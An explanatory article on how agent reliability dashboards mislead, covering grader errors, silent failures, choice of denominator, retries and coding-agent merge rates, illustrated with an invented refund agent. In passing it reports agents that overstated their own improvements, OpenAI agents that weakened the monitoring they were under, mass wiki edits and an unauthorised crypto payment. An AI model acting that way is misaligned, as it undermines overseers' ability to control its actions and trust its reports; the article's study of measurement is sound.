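# Misleading metrics and visualisations in agent reliability dashboards

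## What an agent reliability dashboard shows and how it can mislead

An agent reliability dashboard is a set of screens that people use to track how often an AI agent does its work correctly and to investigate the cases where it didn't. It typically shows a success rate, a count of failures, a line chart of the success rate over recent weeks, and a viewer that lays out a single case action by action. Software and people turn records of what the agent did into these verdicts, numbers and charts, and each step loses some information about what happened.

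An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, that let it act as well as answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared set of naming rules for monitoring software, gives the example of a model that emails a colleague or completes a financial transaction for its user. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, in a loop run by a program that engineers call the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a success rate reflects both.

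A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end state. A step is one recorded action within the run, such as a database lookup, and its result. The trace is the stored record of the whole run, including model calls, tool calls, results and times. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares it to the execution trace that programmers read when they debug ordinary software. The grader decides whether a run passed or failed. It can be a program that checks a database, or a person or second language model that reads the trace.

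Vendors define these terms differently, which affects how to read the numbers in their products. Anthropic calls a run a "trial". LangChain's *Observability concepts* defines a "run" in LangSmith, a monitoring product, as a single step, so a LangSmith chart of errors per run shows errors per step. OpenAI's *Tracing* defines a trace as the steps within one turn of a session, and a session can contain several turns. A three-turn refund conversation might therefore produce three traces, where another product would store one.

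People use these dashboards for different purposes. Some need to decide whether to release an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. Others need to decide how much an agent may do without human checks. The same paper notes that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Engineers want to find and fix faults, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends graded traces for spotting regressions and understanding why an agent succeeds or fails. Compliance staff also use these tools, according to *Traccia* (2026), which describes one such platform.

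*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems, carried out 20 in-depth case studies, and found that reliability was the top development challenge. It also found that 74% of the production agents depended mainly on human evaluation, so at the time of the survey, the percentages on a dashboard were quite often based on grading by people.

### Two kinds of dashboard

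Princeton University's public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks 15 agents on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. It shows each agent's success rate beside twelve metrics of how dependable it is. The researchers chose the tasks, have reference answers and can run every task several times. They publish corrections on the page, including one made after they found three ways an agent could reach the answers to the general-assistant benchmark. One of these ways was through an input file that stored the answer next to the question.

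An operator's trace viewer covers one company's own agents, often while they work. OpenAI's shows the recorded inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. *ClawTrace* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer that adds the dollar cost of each step and nests the work of helper agents under the step that launched them. A trace viewer often sits beneath an overview. The overview in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) lists every evaluation job with its pass rate, error rate, cost and runtime per task, and a language model writes the interpretive part of each report, including the verdict. Operators usually have no answer key for live traffic, and Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring in production.

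### An invented example

The following example and its figures are invented. A shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. In one week, the shop assigned the agent 1,000 tasks. The agent finished 900 runs, and the grader marked 864 of them as passed. The dashboard's main panel shows "96% success, 36 failures". When a manager clicks on one of the failures, a timeline opens with step 4 in red. Next to it is a diagram with a branch, which is a second continuation of the same run from an intermediate step. This branch starts from step 4 and succeeded.

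### From event to picture

The agent's work reaches that panel through five stages: event, record, verdict, aggregate and picture. In one of the 864 passing runs, for example, a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. The agent checks who she is, finds the order, reads the refund policy, asks the payment service to return $40 and replies to her.

The event is everything that took place, including much that no software watches, such as whether the lamp was cracked and whether the money reached her account on Thursday. It is also only one of the ways the run could have gone. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the model allowed it, and agents still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) says that showing how an agent behaves across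 many attempts takes many runs, which production does not supply. In ordinary operation the agent handles a customer's request once, so the log cannot show the other ways the lamp case might have gone.

Next, logging code records part of the event. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that developers widely record individual model and tool calls, but less consistently record the exchanges between agents, the agent's reasoning and the permissions under which it acted. For the lamp, the trace will probably contain the payment service's reply, but it may well not contain the rule that allowed the agent to pay out $40 or the age of the policy text it relied on. Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the logging code left out. Recording more fields does not necessarily help if they are the wrong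 ones.

Some systems then shorten the record further. Yuan and colleagues compile each session into a summary of roughly 1.5 kilobytes, small enough for a language model to read dozens at once. It lists total cost, the five most expensive steps, repeated tool calls, use of helper agents, and steps whose results match known error patterns. That selection is sensible for finding waste and bugs, which is their purpose. But a cheap lookup that returned the wrong policy, once and without an error message, would not be listed.

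The pass/fail verdict leaves out the most information about a run. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent with four graders, which check the agent's tone, whether the refund went through, whether the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount to 100 or less, and whether the conversation took at most ten turns. If the team scores such a test as all-or-nothing, a run that took eleven turns and a run that never paid the customer both count as "fail". Anthropic recommends partial credit for this reason.

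Graders can also wrongly pass or fail an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic staff fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, and its score rose to 95% with no change to its weights. Because they made both changes before reporting the new score, it doesn't show how many of the 53 points came from the grading fixes.

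The aggregate score combines 900 verdicts into one percentage, to which the lamp run contributes about a ninth of a point. A manager who sees only that percentage can't tell which tasks failed, or whether a failure was a formatting slip or a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents with the same success rate, one that always fails on the same few tasks and one that fails at random. Gains on some tasks can also hide losses on others. Yuan and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark of 84 tasks on which human-curated instructions raised the mean pass rate by 16.2 percentage points but lowered the pass rate on 16 of the tasks.

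The last step is drawing the chart, where a designer chooses what to show. Most readers won't see what the chart leaves out, such as the number of cases behind each value and the uncertainty around it. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) uses "mirage" for a chart that seems at a glance to support a message that a closer look would undermine. Its main example is a chart of energy use by country from 2000 to 2012. Plotted as a world total, energy use falls sharply in the final year. Plotted as an average per country, it rises sharply. Both changes come from missing data, which neither line chart shows. Only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had figures for 2012, and they use more energy than the rest.

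The fault in that example was in the collected data but only became misleading two stages later. McNutt and colleagues trace errors through four stages: curating data, wrangling it into shape, visualising it and reading the result. The same approach suits agents, but errors have one more place to enter because, unlike a sale, a successful run has to be judged a success by a person or a program before it can be charted.

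### Overstated reliability and untested causes

A reader can misinterpret the refund dashboard in two ways. They can overestimate how often or how dependably the agent succeeds. They can also infer a cause from a display that shows only order or co-occurrence, for example by concluding that step 4 made a run fail because step 4 is red and the run failed.

There is good experimental evidence that people infer causation from charts that show only correlation. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6 and showed them to 136 participants as a bar chart, a line chart, a scatter plot or a short text. They labelled the same data as different topics, such as breakfast and school grades, or Internet Explorer use and the murder rate. Participants correctly agreed that the two quantities were correlated,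 but they also tended to agree that one caused the other, most strongly when they saw the bar chart or the text, which both reduced the data to two group averages. Follow-up experiments attributed part of the effect to this aggregation, which is a concern for dashboards because they mostly show aggregated data. Switching to another chart type would not solve the problem, since *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) stresses that the illusion appeared with every chart type in the 2019 study. The participants were online crowdworkers looking at simple plots, not engineers looking at agent timelines, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But training alone should not be expected to make engineers immune, because, as Xiong and colleagues note, even scientists sometimes confuse correlation with causation.

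Better measurement can correct overstated reliability. Each refund either reached the customer or did not, regardless of what the dashboard shows, and the shop can find out by checking the payment ledger, examining more tasks, and running the same task several times. A claim that step 4 caused a failure is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened if step 4 had gone differently, and that run never took place. More logging of the original run can make step 4 seem a more or less likely cause, but it can't show how the other run would have gone. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an outdated memory entry at step 3 that surfaces as a failure only at step 18. In a case like that, the step where the trouble appears is a poor guide to where it began.

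To show that a step caused a failure, someone has to change that step, let the run continue and check whether the outcome changes. Wang and colleagues found that most methods for assigning blame in failed runs instead infer responsibility from the recorded traces, which can identify plausible sources but can't show that fixing them would have helped. DoVer, one of the exceptions, edits a suspected message, instruction or plan and then re-executes the work that follows.

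The two remedies solve separate problems. If the shop applied a perfect grader to every task, it would know its true success rate for the week but learn nothing new about step 4. If its engineers showed by experiment that step 4 did cause that one run to fail, they would have a bug to fix, but the 96% would be no more or less trustworthy than before. Decisions about release and autonomy depend mostly on the success rate, while debugging depends mostly on the cause of a failure. However, a team that blames last Tuesday's update for a drop in the rate needs to be right about both the rate and the cause.

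Interventions are also harder to arrange than measurements. Wang and colleagues list irreversible actions, dependence on outside systems and the cost of execution as obstacles. The shop cannot rerun the lamp case against its live payment service without risking a second $40, so it needs a copy of the order database and a stand-in for the payment service before it can test step 4.

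## Deciding whether a run succeeded

The refund dashboard's 96% is based on 864 "passed" verdicts, so its meaning depends on where those verdicts came from. The main risk is a false pass, where the grader marks a failed run as a success. Verdicts commonly come from five sources, and the cheap ones tend to miss the most failures.

| Source of the verdict | What it misses in the refund example | What it costs |
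|---|---|---|
| No error in the trace | A refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong customer | Almost nothing, since the log already exists |
| The agent's own report | Anything the agent misunderstood | At most one more model call per run |
| A check of the final state | A skipped identity check, or a wrong explanation to the customer | Someone has to write and maintain the right answer for every task |
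| A model grader | Plausible mistakes, and facts that never reached the trace | A model call per run, plus regular audits by people |
| Human review | Details that a hurried reviewer overlooks | Staff time for every run, so usually only a sample |

### Silent failures

A silent failure is a failed run that raises no error and so looks normal in the trace. If the refund agent misreads an order and pays $14 instead of $40, the payment goes through and every step in the timeline is green.

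In one study of coding agents, a model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks (Mehta, 2026, summarised in Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). The study, *Confident and Wrong*, tested four models on 50 bug reports from five Python projects. It ran each model five times on each bug, for 1,000 runs in total, and checked the results with the project's own tests. Another 750 runs tried extra prompts meant to prevent misreadings, but these left the success rates almost unchanged.

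| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

A dashboard that counted submitted fixes would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, but Gemini did better than GPT-5 on the tests. Many of Gemini's failures were also visible because those runs ended without a submitted fix.

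Repeating the runs doesn't necessarily expose the problem. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix in all five runs, and the wrong fixes for a given task were similar. In all five of its runs on one task, Claude read the bug report as a request for a warning message, when the right fix was to remove an unwanted data conversion, which took four lines. An operator who saw five similar, complete, error-free runs would probably take them as a good sign.

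Mehta also applied the correct fix to some projects before the agent started, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model still edited the working code in at least 60% of runs. The equivalent mistake for the shop would be to refund a customer twice, and a count of completed refunds would record the second refund as a success.

Some warning signs are easy to compute, but they're weak. Shorter runs were somewhat more likely to belong to tasks with consistent silent failures (a correlation of −0.26). A detector for repeated commands caught every task on which Gemini never submitted a fix, but an operator could already see those failures. The study used one simple harness and one programming language, and Jarmak treats it as directional evidence, not as an estimate of how often agents fail. The 44% therefore shouldn't be applied to refunds. But there too, finishing a task is different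 from doing it correctly, and an error log only helps to check whether the task was finished.

### The agent's own report

An agent's own report of success is limited evidence, because an agent that misread the task will usually judge its work by the same misreading. Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent revised its work in 54 cycles and claimed an improvement every time, although the measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them. The gap between claimed and measured improvement disappeared on a task where the judge could verify success from the output, which suggests that missing information caused the false claims more than a general tendency to overstate improvement did.

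Numerical confidence ratings have a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then calculated how often a success received a higher rating than a failure. Random ratings would score about 0.5. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for simulated airline customer service lists scores between 0.42 and 0.75 for 13 agents. Such ratings may help people decide which runs to look at first, but they can't establish whether a run succeeded.

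An agent with enough access can also affect the record of its run. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. This is a good reason to store the trace and the verdict where the agent can't change them.

### Checks of the final state

A program can check what the agent changed rather than what it wrote. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind those airline scores, compares the database at the end of a run with a target state. The refund shop could compare its payment ledger with the refund each customer was due. This is usually the strongest automatic check available, but it depends on an answer key that can be wrong.

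Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench task by task in *SABER*. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed certificates only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Other keys listed the wrong passengers or accepted only one of several valid orders of actions. From these findings, Rabanser and colleagues counted 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having errors in the key or the task description.

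After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks, GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, which put GPT-5 ahead. They also clarified vague instructions, so the gains don't come from corrected answer keys alone.

The Princeton team dropped the 24 tasks and kept the other 26. Across 13 agents, accuracy ranged from 21.3% to 58.8% on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks, and from 32.1% to 83.1% on the page for the 26 clean tasks. Some of that rise could reflect easier tasks, since the team removed the 24 tasks instead of re-marking them correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety improved for almost every agent, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Predictability improved because an agent that is confident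 and right looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Consistency is less sensitive to these errors, since an agent wrongly marked as failing all five runs gets the same perfect consistency score as one that passes all five.

Even a correct key can be too weak. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks (a separate count from the 24 above) whose reference solution never changes the database. On those tasks, the check can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. The refund shop would have this problem with every request it should refuse, because a correct refusal and a crashed agent both leave the ledger with no payment.

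Final-state checks can also understate reliability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which the agent cancelled two bookings as asked and correctly reported that the remaining flights cost $708. The database was correct, but the grader failed the run because the answer key listed "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited small samples of failing verdicts and found that 5 of 23 were wrong on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks database records in an office system. Error rates therefore depend on the particular check, so a team has to measure the rate for the checks it uses.

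### Missing records

Sometimes the grader lacks the information it needs, for example because the ledger export fails, the trace breaks off, or the reference answer doesn't load. The correct verdict is then "unknown", but software often records a pass when no problem has been reported. Jarmak gives the example of a test program that finds no tests to run and returns the code for success.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found a faulty grader in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A broken build had left one task's grader without its reference answer, and the grader gave credit for wrong outputs. After the repair, the task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Nobody could have spotted the fault from a dashboard, because a pass rate of about 50% looks ordinary.

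*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated office, voids a run if its scripted events didn't happen as planned and leaves it unscored if the grader can't decide one of the checks. A production dashboard can similarly show separate counts for passed, failed and unknown runs, and list unfinished runs separately. The unknown runs need watching too, because a problem that breaks the logging may well break the agent as well. If the payment service times out, for example, the shop could lose both the refund and the record of it.

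### Model graders and human reviewers

Some questions, such as whether the agent explained the refund policy correctly, can't be answered from a ledger. They require reading the conversation, which a language model can do for every run. Jarmak recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, and notes research showing that model graders can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and text from their own model. *CoworkerBench* requires its model grader to quote evidence for each decision, and a program then looks up every quote. A false quote is recorded as a grader error but doesn't change the verdict, which lets the developers track how accurately the grader quotes evidence.

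Model graders are usually judged against human labels, but people make mistakes too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a set of human-labelled agent runs, and found 8 false passes. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent picked a phone screenshot.

Whether a run succeeded is often arguable. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from a grader of coding tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts marked a run as a failure, on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the grader required. More careful grading won't settle the arguable verdicts, so someone has to write down what counts as success. Jarmak cites a project by Cemri and colleagues in which six people labelled runs, compared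 their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely. They then tested an automatic grader against their labels.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of a grader

Teams often justify a grader by how often it agrees with people. The following example uses Jarmak's numbers but treats one of the two raters as an expert and the other as the grader.

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail |
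|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 85 | 5 |
| Grader: fail | 5 | 5 |

The grader and the expert agreed on 90 of 100 runs, but the grader missed 5 of the 10 failures the expert found. A grader that passed every run without checking it would also agree with the expert 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a common remedy. It asks how much two raters agree beyond what their overall pass rates would produce by chance. Both raters pass 90% of runs here, so chance alone would have them both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is the achieved share of the remaining room for agreement:

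(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A grader that passes every run gets a kappa of zero, so kappa is a better warning than raw agreement. However, kappa changes with the share of failures in the sample and doesn't distinguish false passes from false failures. The two useful numbers for a dashboard are the share of good runs that the grader passes (85 of 90, or 94%) and the share of bad runs that it passes (5 of 10, or 50%).

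To estimate the second number, an audit needs enough bad runs. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, checked 128 of its grader's decisions by hand and found three false passes and three false failures. It also planted 180 errors in documents, such as damaged files and wrong content, and the grader caught 174. Planting errors is a quick way to get bad cases, though real agents may make subtler mistakes than the ones developers think of.

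### Correcting the success rate

A team that knows both pass rates can correct the headline figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a formula for this that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Suppose the shop's grader passes 99% of good runs and 60% of bad ones (these figures are invented, like the rest of the example). Let s be the true success rate among the 900 finished runs. The runs that pass are then 99% of the good ones plus 60% of the bad ones:

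0.96 = 0.99 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (0.96 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.39 ≈ 92.3%

Of the 900 runs, about 831 are good and 69 are bad. Around 42 of the bad runs are among the 864 that passed. The 36 "failures" on the panel are about 28 real ones and 8 good runs that the grader rejected. The true number of failures is therefore nearly twice the number shown, and an engineer who reads all 36 flagged runs would see fewer than half of the real failures.

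The 92.3% is less precise than it looks. If the 60% comes from an audit of 25 bad runs, 15 of which the grader passed, its 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 77%. Putting those two values into the formula gives a true success rate between about 86% and 95%.

Even that range treats the 96% and the 99% as exact. Lee and colleagues' interval includes the sampling error in all three numbers. If the 99% came from 99 of 100 audited good runs, their method would give a range of about 86% to 100%, which no longer rules out the original 96%. Most of the extra width comes from the 99%, because most runs are good and a small error in how the grader treats them affects hundreds of verdicts. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot audit of about ten good and ten bad cases to decide how to divide the remaining labelling. With the shop's numbers, about 70% of the labels should go to good runs.

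How staff choose runs for the audit also matters. If they looked for bad runs only among the 36 that the grader had failed, they would conclude that it never gives a false pass, because it would have caught every bad run they found. They would need to review about 325 randomly chosen runs to find 25 bad ones, but those reviews would already give a direct estimate of the success rate, with an interval of about 89% to 95%. Using the same labels in the correction would roughly double the error, because this grader passes so many bad runs. The correction makes more sense when the shop measures the grader once and uses the result for many later weeks, or when the grader is much better.

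### When the correction fails

Reusing an old audit is safe only if the grader's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that their method still works when the audit and the live data differ in distribution, as they would if the audit deliberately included extra failures. But the method can't detect that the grader has become more lenient.

The error rates can shift even if nobody touches the grader. Suppose it passes 30% of bad runs on simple refunds and 90% on disputed ones, and the bad runs in the audit were half of each kind, which gives the average of 60%. Later, five in six bad runs come from disputes. The average is now 80%, and an observed 96% means

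(0.96 − 0.80) / (0.99 − 0.80) ≈ 84.2%

A dashboard using the old audit would still show 92.3%. Measuring error rates separately for each type of task would fix this case, but it would require a larger audit.

Changing the agent causes the same problem, because a new model may make mistakes that the grader is less likely to catch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a grader on one model's output and applying the result to another's without justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. The paper recommends that reports state whether a score is corrected, how large the audit was, whether it covered each model separately, and which sources of error the interval includes. Jarmak would repeat the audit whenever the type of work, the grading instructions, the response format or the model generation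 changes. Jarmak would also store the grader's version with each audit sample, since a provider can replace the underlying model without changing its public name.

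## Counting failures and choosing the denominator

The corrected success rate of 92.3% applies only to the 900 runs that the refund agent finished. The shop assigned 1,000 tasks, and a manager who reads "96% success, 36 failures" can't tell what happened to the other 100. Correcting for the grader's errors lowered the rate by about four points. Including the unfinished tasks in the denominator could lower it by another nine points, so in this example the choice of denominator can matter more than the grader's errors.

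### What counts as one failure

A dashboard can count failed runs, failed tasks, affected users or incidents. An incident is usually a group of related events that people investigate together, and it can be any size.

About 69 of the refund agent's finished runs went wrong. Suppose the agent applied the same outdated refund policy in 40 of them. An engineer might count those 40 runs as one incident, so there would be at most 30 incidents for the week. If some customers had more than one failed run, fewer than 69 customers were affected. Engineers can use the incident count to plan repairs, and the shop can use the customer count to see how many people it owes an apology. But a rate needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. Thirty incidents in 900 runs would suggest a success rate of 96.7%, although nearly 8% of the runs failed.

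Real incident lists have this problem too. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that made one unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. A tally counts each of these as one incident unless it weights them by severity.

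### Unfinished runs

The success rate over all assigned tasks is between 83.1% (831 / 1,000), if none of the 100 unfinished refund runs would have succeeded, and 93.1% (931 / 1,000), if all of them would have. Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't narrow with more data of the same kind. If the shop assigned another 10,000 tasks and a tenth of them went unfinished, the gap would still be ten points. The 831 is itself an estimate, and the range doesn't include its sampling error from the grader audit.

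The success rate across all 1,000 tasks would be 92.3% only if about 92 of the unfinished runs had succeeded. That's unlikely if the difficult requests are the ones that run out of time. If half of the unfinished runs had succeeded, the rate would be 88.1%.

The range estimates how the agent would have done if nothing had stopped it. A manager may instead want to know how many customers got the right refund from the agent, and for that count an unfinished run is normally a failure. The exception is a run that paid the customer and then crashed before replying. The shop can find those runs by looking up the 100 tasks in its payment ledger, which is probably easier than agreeing on the assumptions behind the range.

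How to treat an unfinished run also depends on why it stopped:

- Timeouts belong in the denominator. A time limit is part of the service, and an agent that goes round in circles until the limit has failed in an ordinary way.
- Crashes are harder. If the payment provider was down for an hour, leaving out that hour is defensible when the shop is comparing two agents, but not when it is reporting how well customers were served. The agent can also cause a crash itself, for example by loading a file too large for the harness.
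- A customer who leaves the chat may have given up or may already have the answer they wanted. The shop can check whether the same customer phoned or wrote again that week, and otherwise record the outcome as unknown.
- Some runs are still going when the week ends. If the dashboard leaves them out, it favours quick tasks, which are often the easy ones. It is better to group tasks by the week the shop assigned them and to mark a week as incomplete until every run has finished or reached its limit.

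A team should write its exclusion rules before it sees the results, because afterwards it can blame almost any failure on something other than the agent. It can also test an exclusion by rerunning the excluded tasks in a copy of the system. If the agent succeeds on them much less often than on the rest, the crashes weren't random and the exclusion inflated the agent's success rate.

### Retries and human rescues

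Retries separate the success rate for runs from the success rate for tasks. Take a second invented agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts, with a harness that allows up to three attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent and the harness notices every failure, 1,000 tasks take about 1,390 runs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed at the first attempt | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
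| Runs that succeed | 973 of 1,390 (70%) |
| Tasks that succeed within three attempts | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The same week therefore has 417 failed runs or 27 failed tasks. Both numbers are correct, but a panel that shows only "97.3% success" hides how often the agent had to retry and what the retries cost.

The 97.3% also generously assumes that attempts are independent and that every failure triggers a retry. Attempts often aren't independent. The coding agents in Mehta's study, for example, sometimes made the same mistake in every run. And a harness usually retries after an error, so it won't retry a silent failure. Retries can also do damage. If the agent refunds $40 for the cracked lamp and crashes before saving the result, a second attempt may pay another $40, and the task then counts as a success.

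Human rescues also need their own category. Suppose an employee notices that the agent is about to pay $14 instead of $40 and corrects the amount. The customer gets the right refund and the ledger check passes, but the agent didn't do the task correctly. Someone deciding whether to remove the human check needs to know how many tasks the agent completed alone. If the share of tasks that need a rescue rises from 5% to 15% and staff catch every one, a chart of completed refunds stays flat and doesn't show that the agent has got worse.

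### A flow from assigned tasks to verified successes

Instead of one percentage, the shop could show what happened to all the tasks it assigned:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of assigned tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 100% | Task queue |
| Finished | 900 | 90.0% | Traces |
| Passed by the grader | 864 | 86.4% | Grader |
| Correct | About 831 | About 83.1% | Estimate from the grader audit |

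The panel's 96% is the third row divided by the second. A manager who sees the whole table can work that out, and can also see that the largest loss comes before grading. The 100 unfinished tasks should appear beside the second row, split by reason, and rescued tasks should have a separate line.

Unlike the other rows, the last is an estimate. Nobody knows which 831 runs were correct, and the figure includes about eight good runs that the grader rejected. A flow diagram that draws it as another narrowing band would suggest that someone had checked each run. The shop should label the figure as an estimate and show the range. It could also report how many successes a person or a reliable ledger check has confirmed, which will be fewer until the shop checks every task.

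### Pull requests from coding agents

Public dashboards of coding agents involve the same choices, with real numbers. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or close without merging. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild* tracks these requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A snapshot from May 2026 includes the following figures, in which "closed" covers merged and rejected requests:

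| Agent | Opened | Closed | Merged | Merged / closed | Merged / opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,079,554 | 1,928,476 | 1,800,742 | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| Google Jules | 237,311 | 221,206 | 205,629 | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| Cursor | 204,823 | 134,423 | 112,562 | 83.7% | 55.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 320,077 | 258,260 | 199,988 | 77.4% | 62.5% |

Cursor is about six points ahead of Copilot on the first rate but more than seven points behind on the second. The order changes because 34% of Cursor's requests were still open, compared with 19% of Copilot's.

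Logicstar divides by closed requests and explains on the page that an open request is either under review or forgotten, neither of which shows success or failure. This reasoning makes sense for a request opened yesterday but is less convincing for a forgotten one, which has done nothing for the person who wanted the change.

The method used for the unfinished refunds also works for the open requests. If maintainers merge none of them, Codex's final rate is 86.6%, and if they merge all of them, it is 93.9%. The range is 62.5% to 81.8% for Copilot and 55.0% to 89.3% for Cursor. Codex therefore stays ahead of Copilot whatever happens to the open requests, but the order of Cursor and Copilot depends on how many of theirs are merged.

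Codex's higher merge rate is weak evidence that it writes better code, because the products open pull requests at different points in the work. Logicstar notes that Codex creates a pull request only after a person has approved the change, while Copilot opens a draft without prior approval. Logicstar advises readers to be very cautious about using merge rates to judge quality.

Two agents that each attempt 100 tasks and produce 60 acceptable changes can have very different merge rates. If users of the first agent privately discard 30 of its bad changes, it opens 70 requests and maintainers merge 60, or 86%. The second opens a request for all 100 changes, so its rate is 60%. Dividing by opened requests instead of closed ones doesn't remove the difference, since the 30 discarded changes never reached GitHub. Outsiders also can't calculate a range, as they can for open requests, because they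 don't know how many changes users discarded. Only the vendors could supply the number of assigned tasks.

PRarena, another public tracker, handles drafts by charting two success rates for each agent, "Ready" and "All" (Willison, 2025, *aavetis/PRarena*). On GitHub, a pull request is "ready" when it is no longer a draft. The "Ready" rate is probably better for comparing Copilot with Codex, because a person has usually looked at the work by the time a request is ready. For Copilot, the "All" rate comes closer to counting every assigned task, but Codex has no public equivalent.

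Trackers also have to identify which pull requests came from an agent. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, identified Codex and Copilot requests by branch name, Jules and Devin requests by the account that opened them, and Claude Code requests by a line in the description. A developer who deletes that line removes the request from the count. Willison warns that his table dramatically undercounts Claude Code, since much of its use never produces an easily identifiable pull request.

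Filtering can greatly change how many pull requests a study counts, even when the starting data is the same. Two 2026 studies began with the same 33,596 requests to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), taken from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) assembled. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) kept almost all of them and divided merged requests by submitted ones. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept 7,156, because it included only closed requests, in projects with permissive licences, that someone other than the request's creator had reviewed or commented on.

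| Agent | Merged / submitted, averaged over task types (Rahman and colleagues) | Merged / closed and reviewed (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 67% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 55% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 45% | 68.0% |

Under the stricter filter, Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 38 points to 10. That filter kept 44% of Copilot's requests but only 9% of Codex's. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex requests had no review comments, so the second column describes an unusual minority of Codex's work. Pinna and colleagues required a review to ensure that each request had received a meaningful evaluation, which is reasonable, but this also removes changes too simple to prompt any comment. For requests that add or change tests, Codex's rate is 84% in one study and 59.6% in the other.

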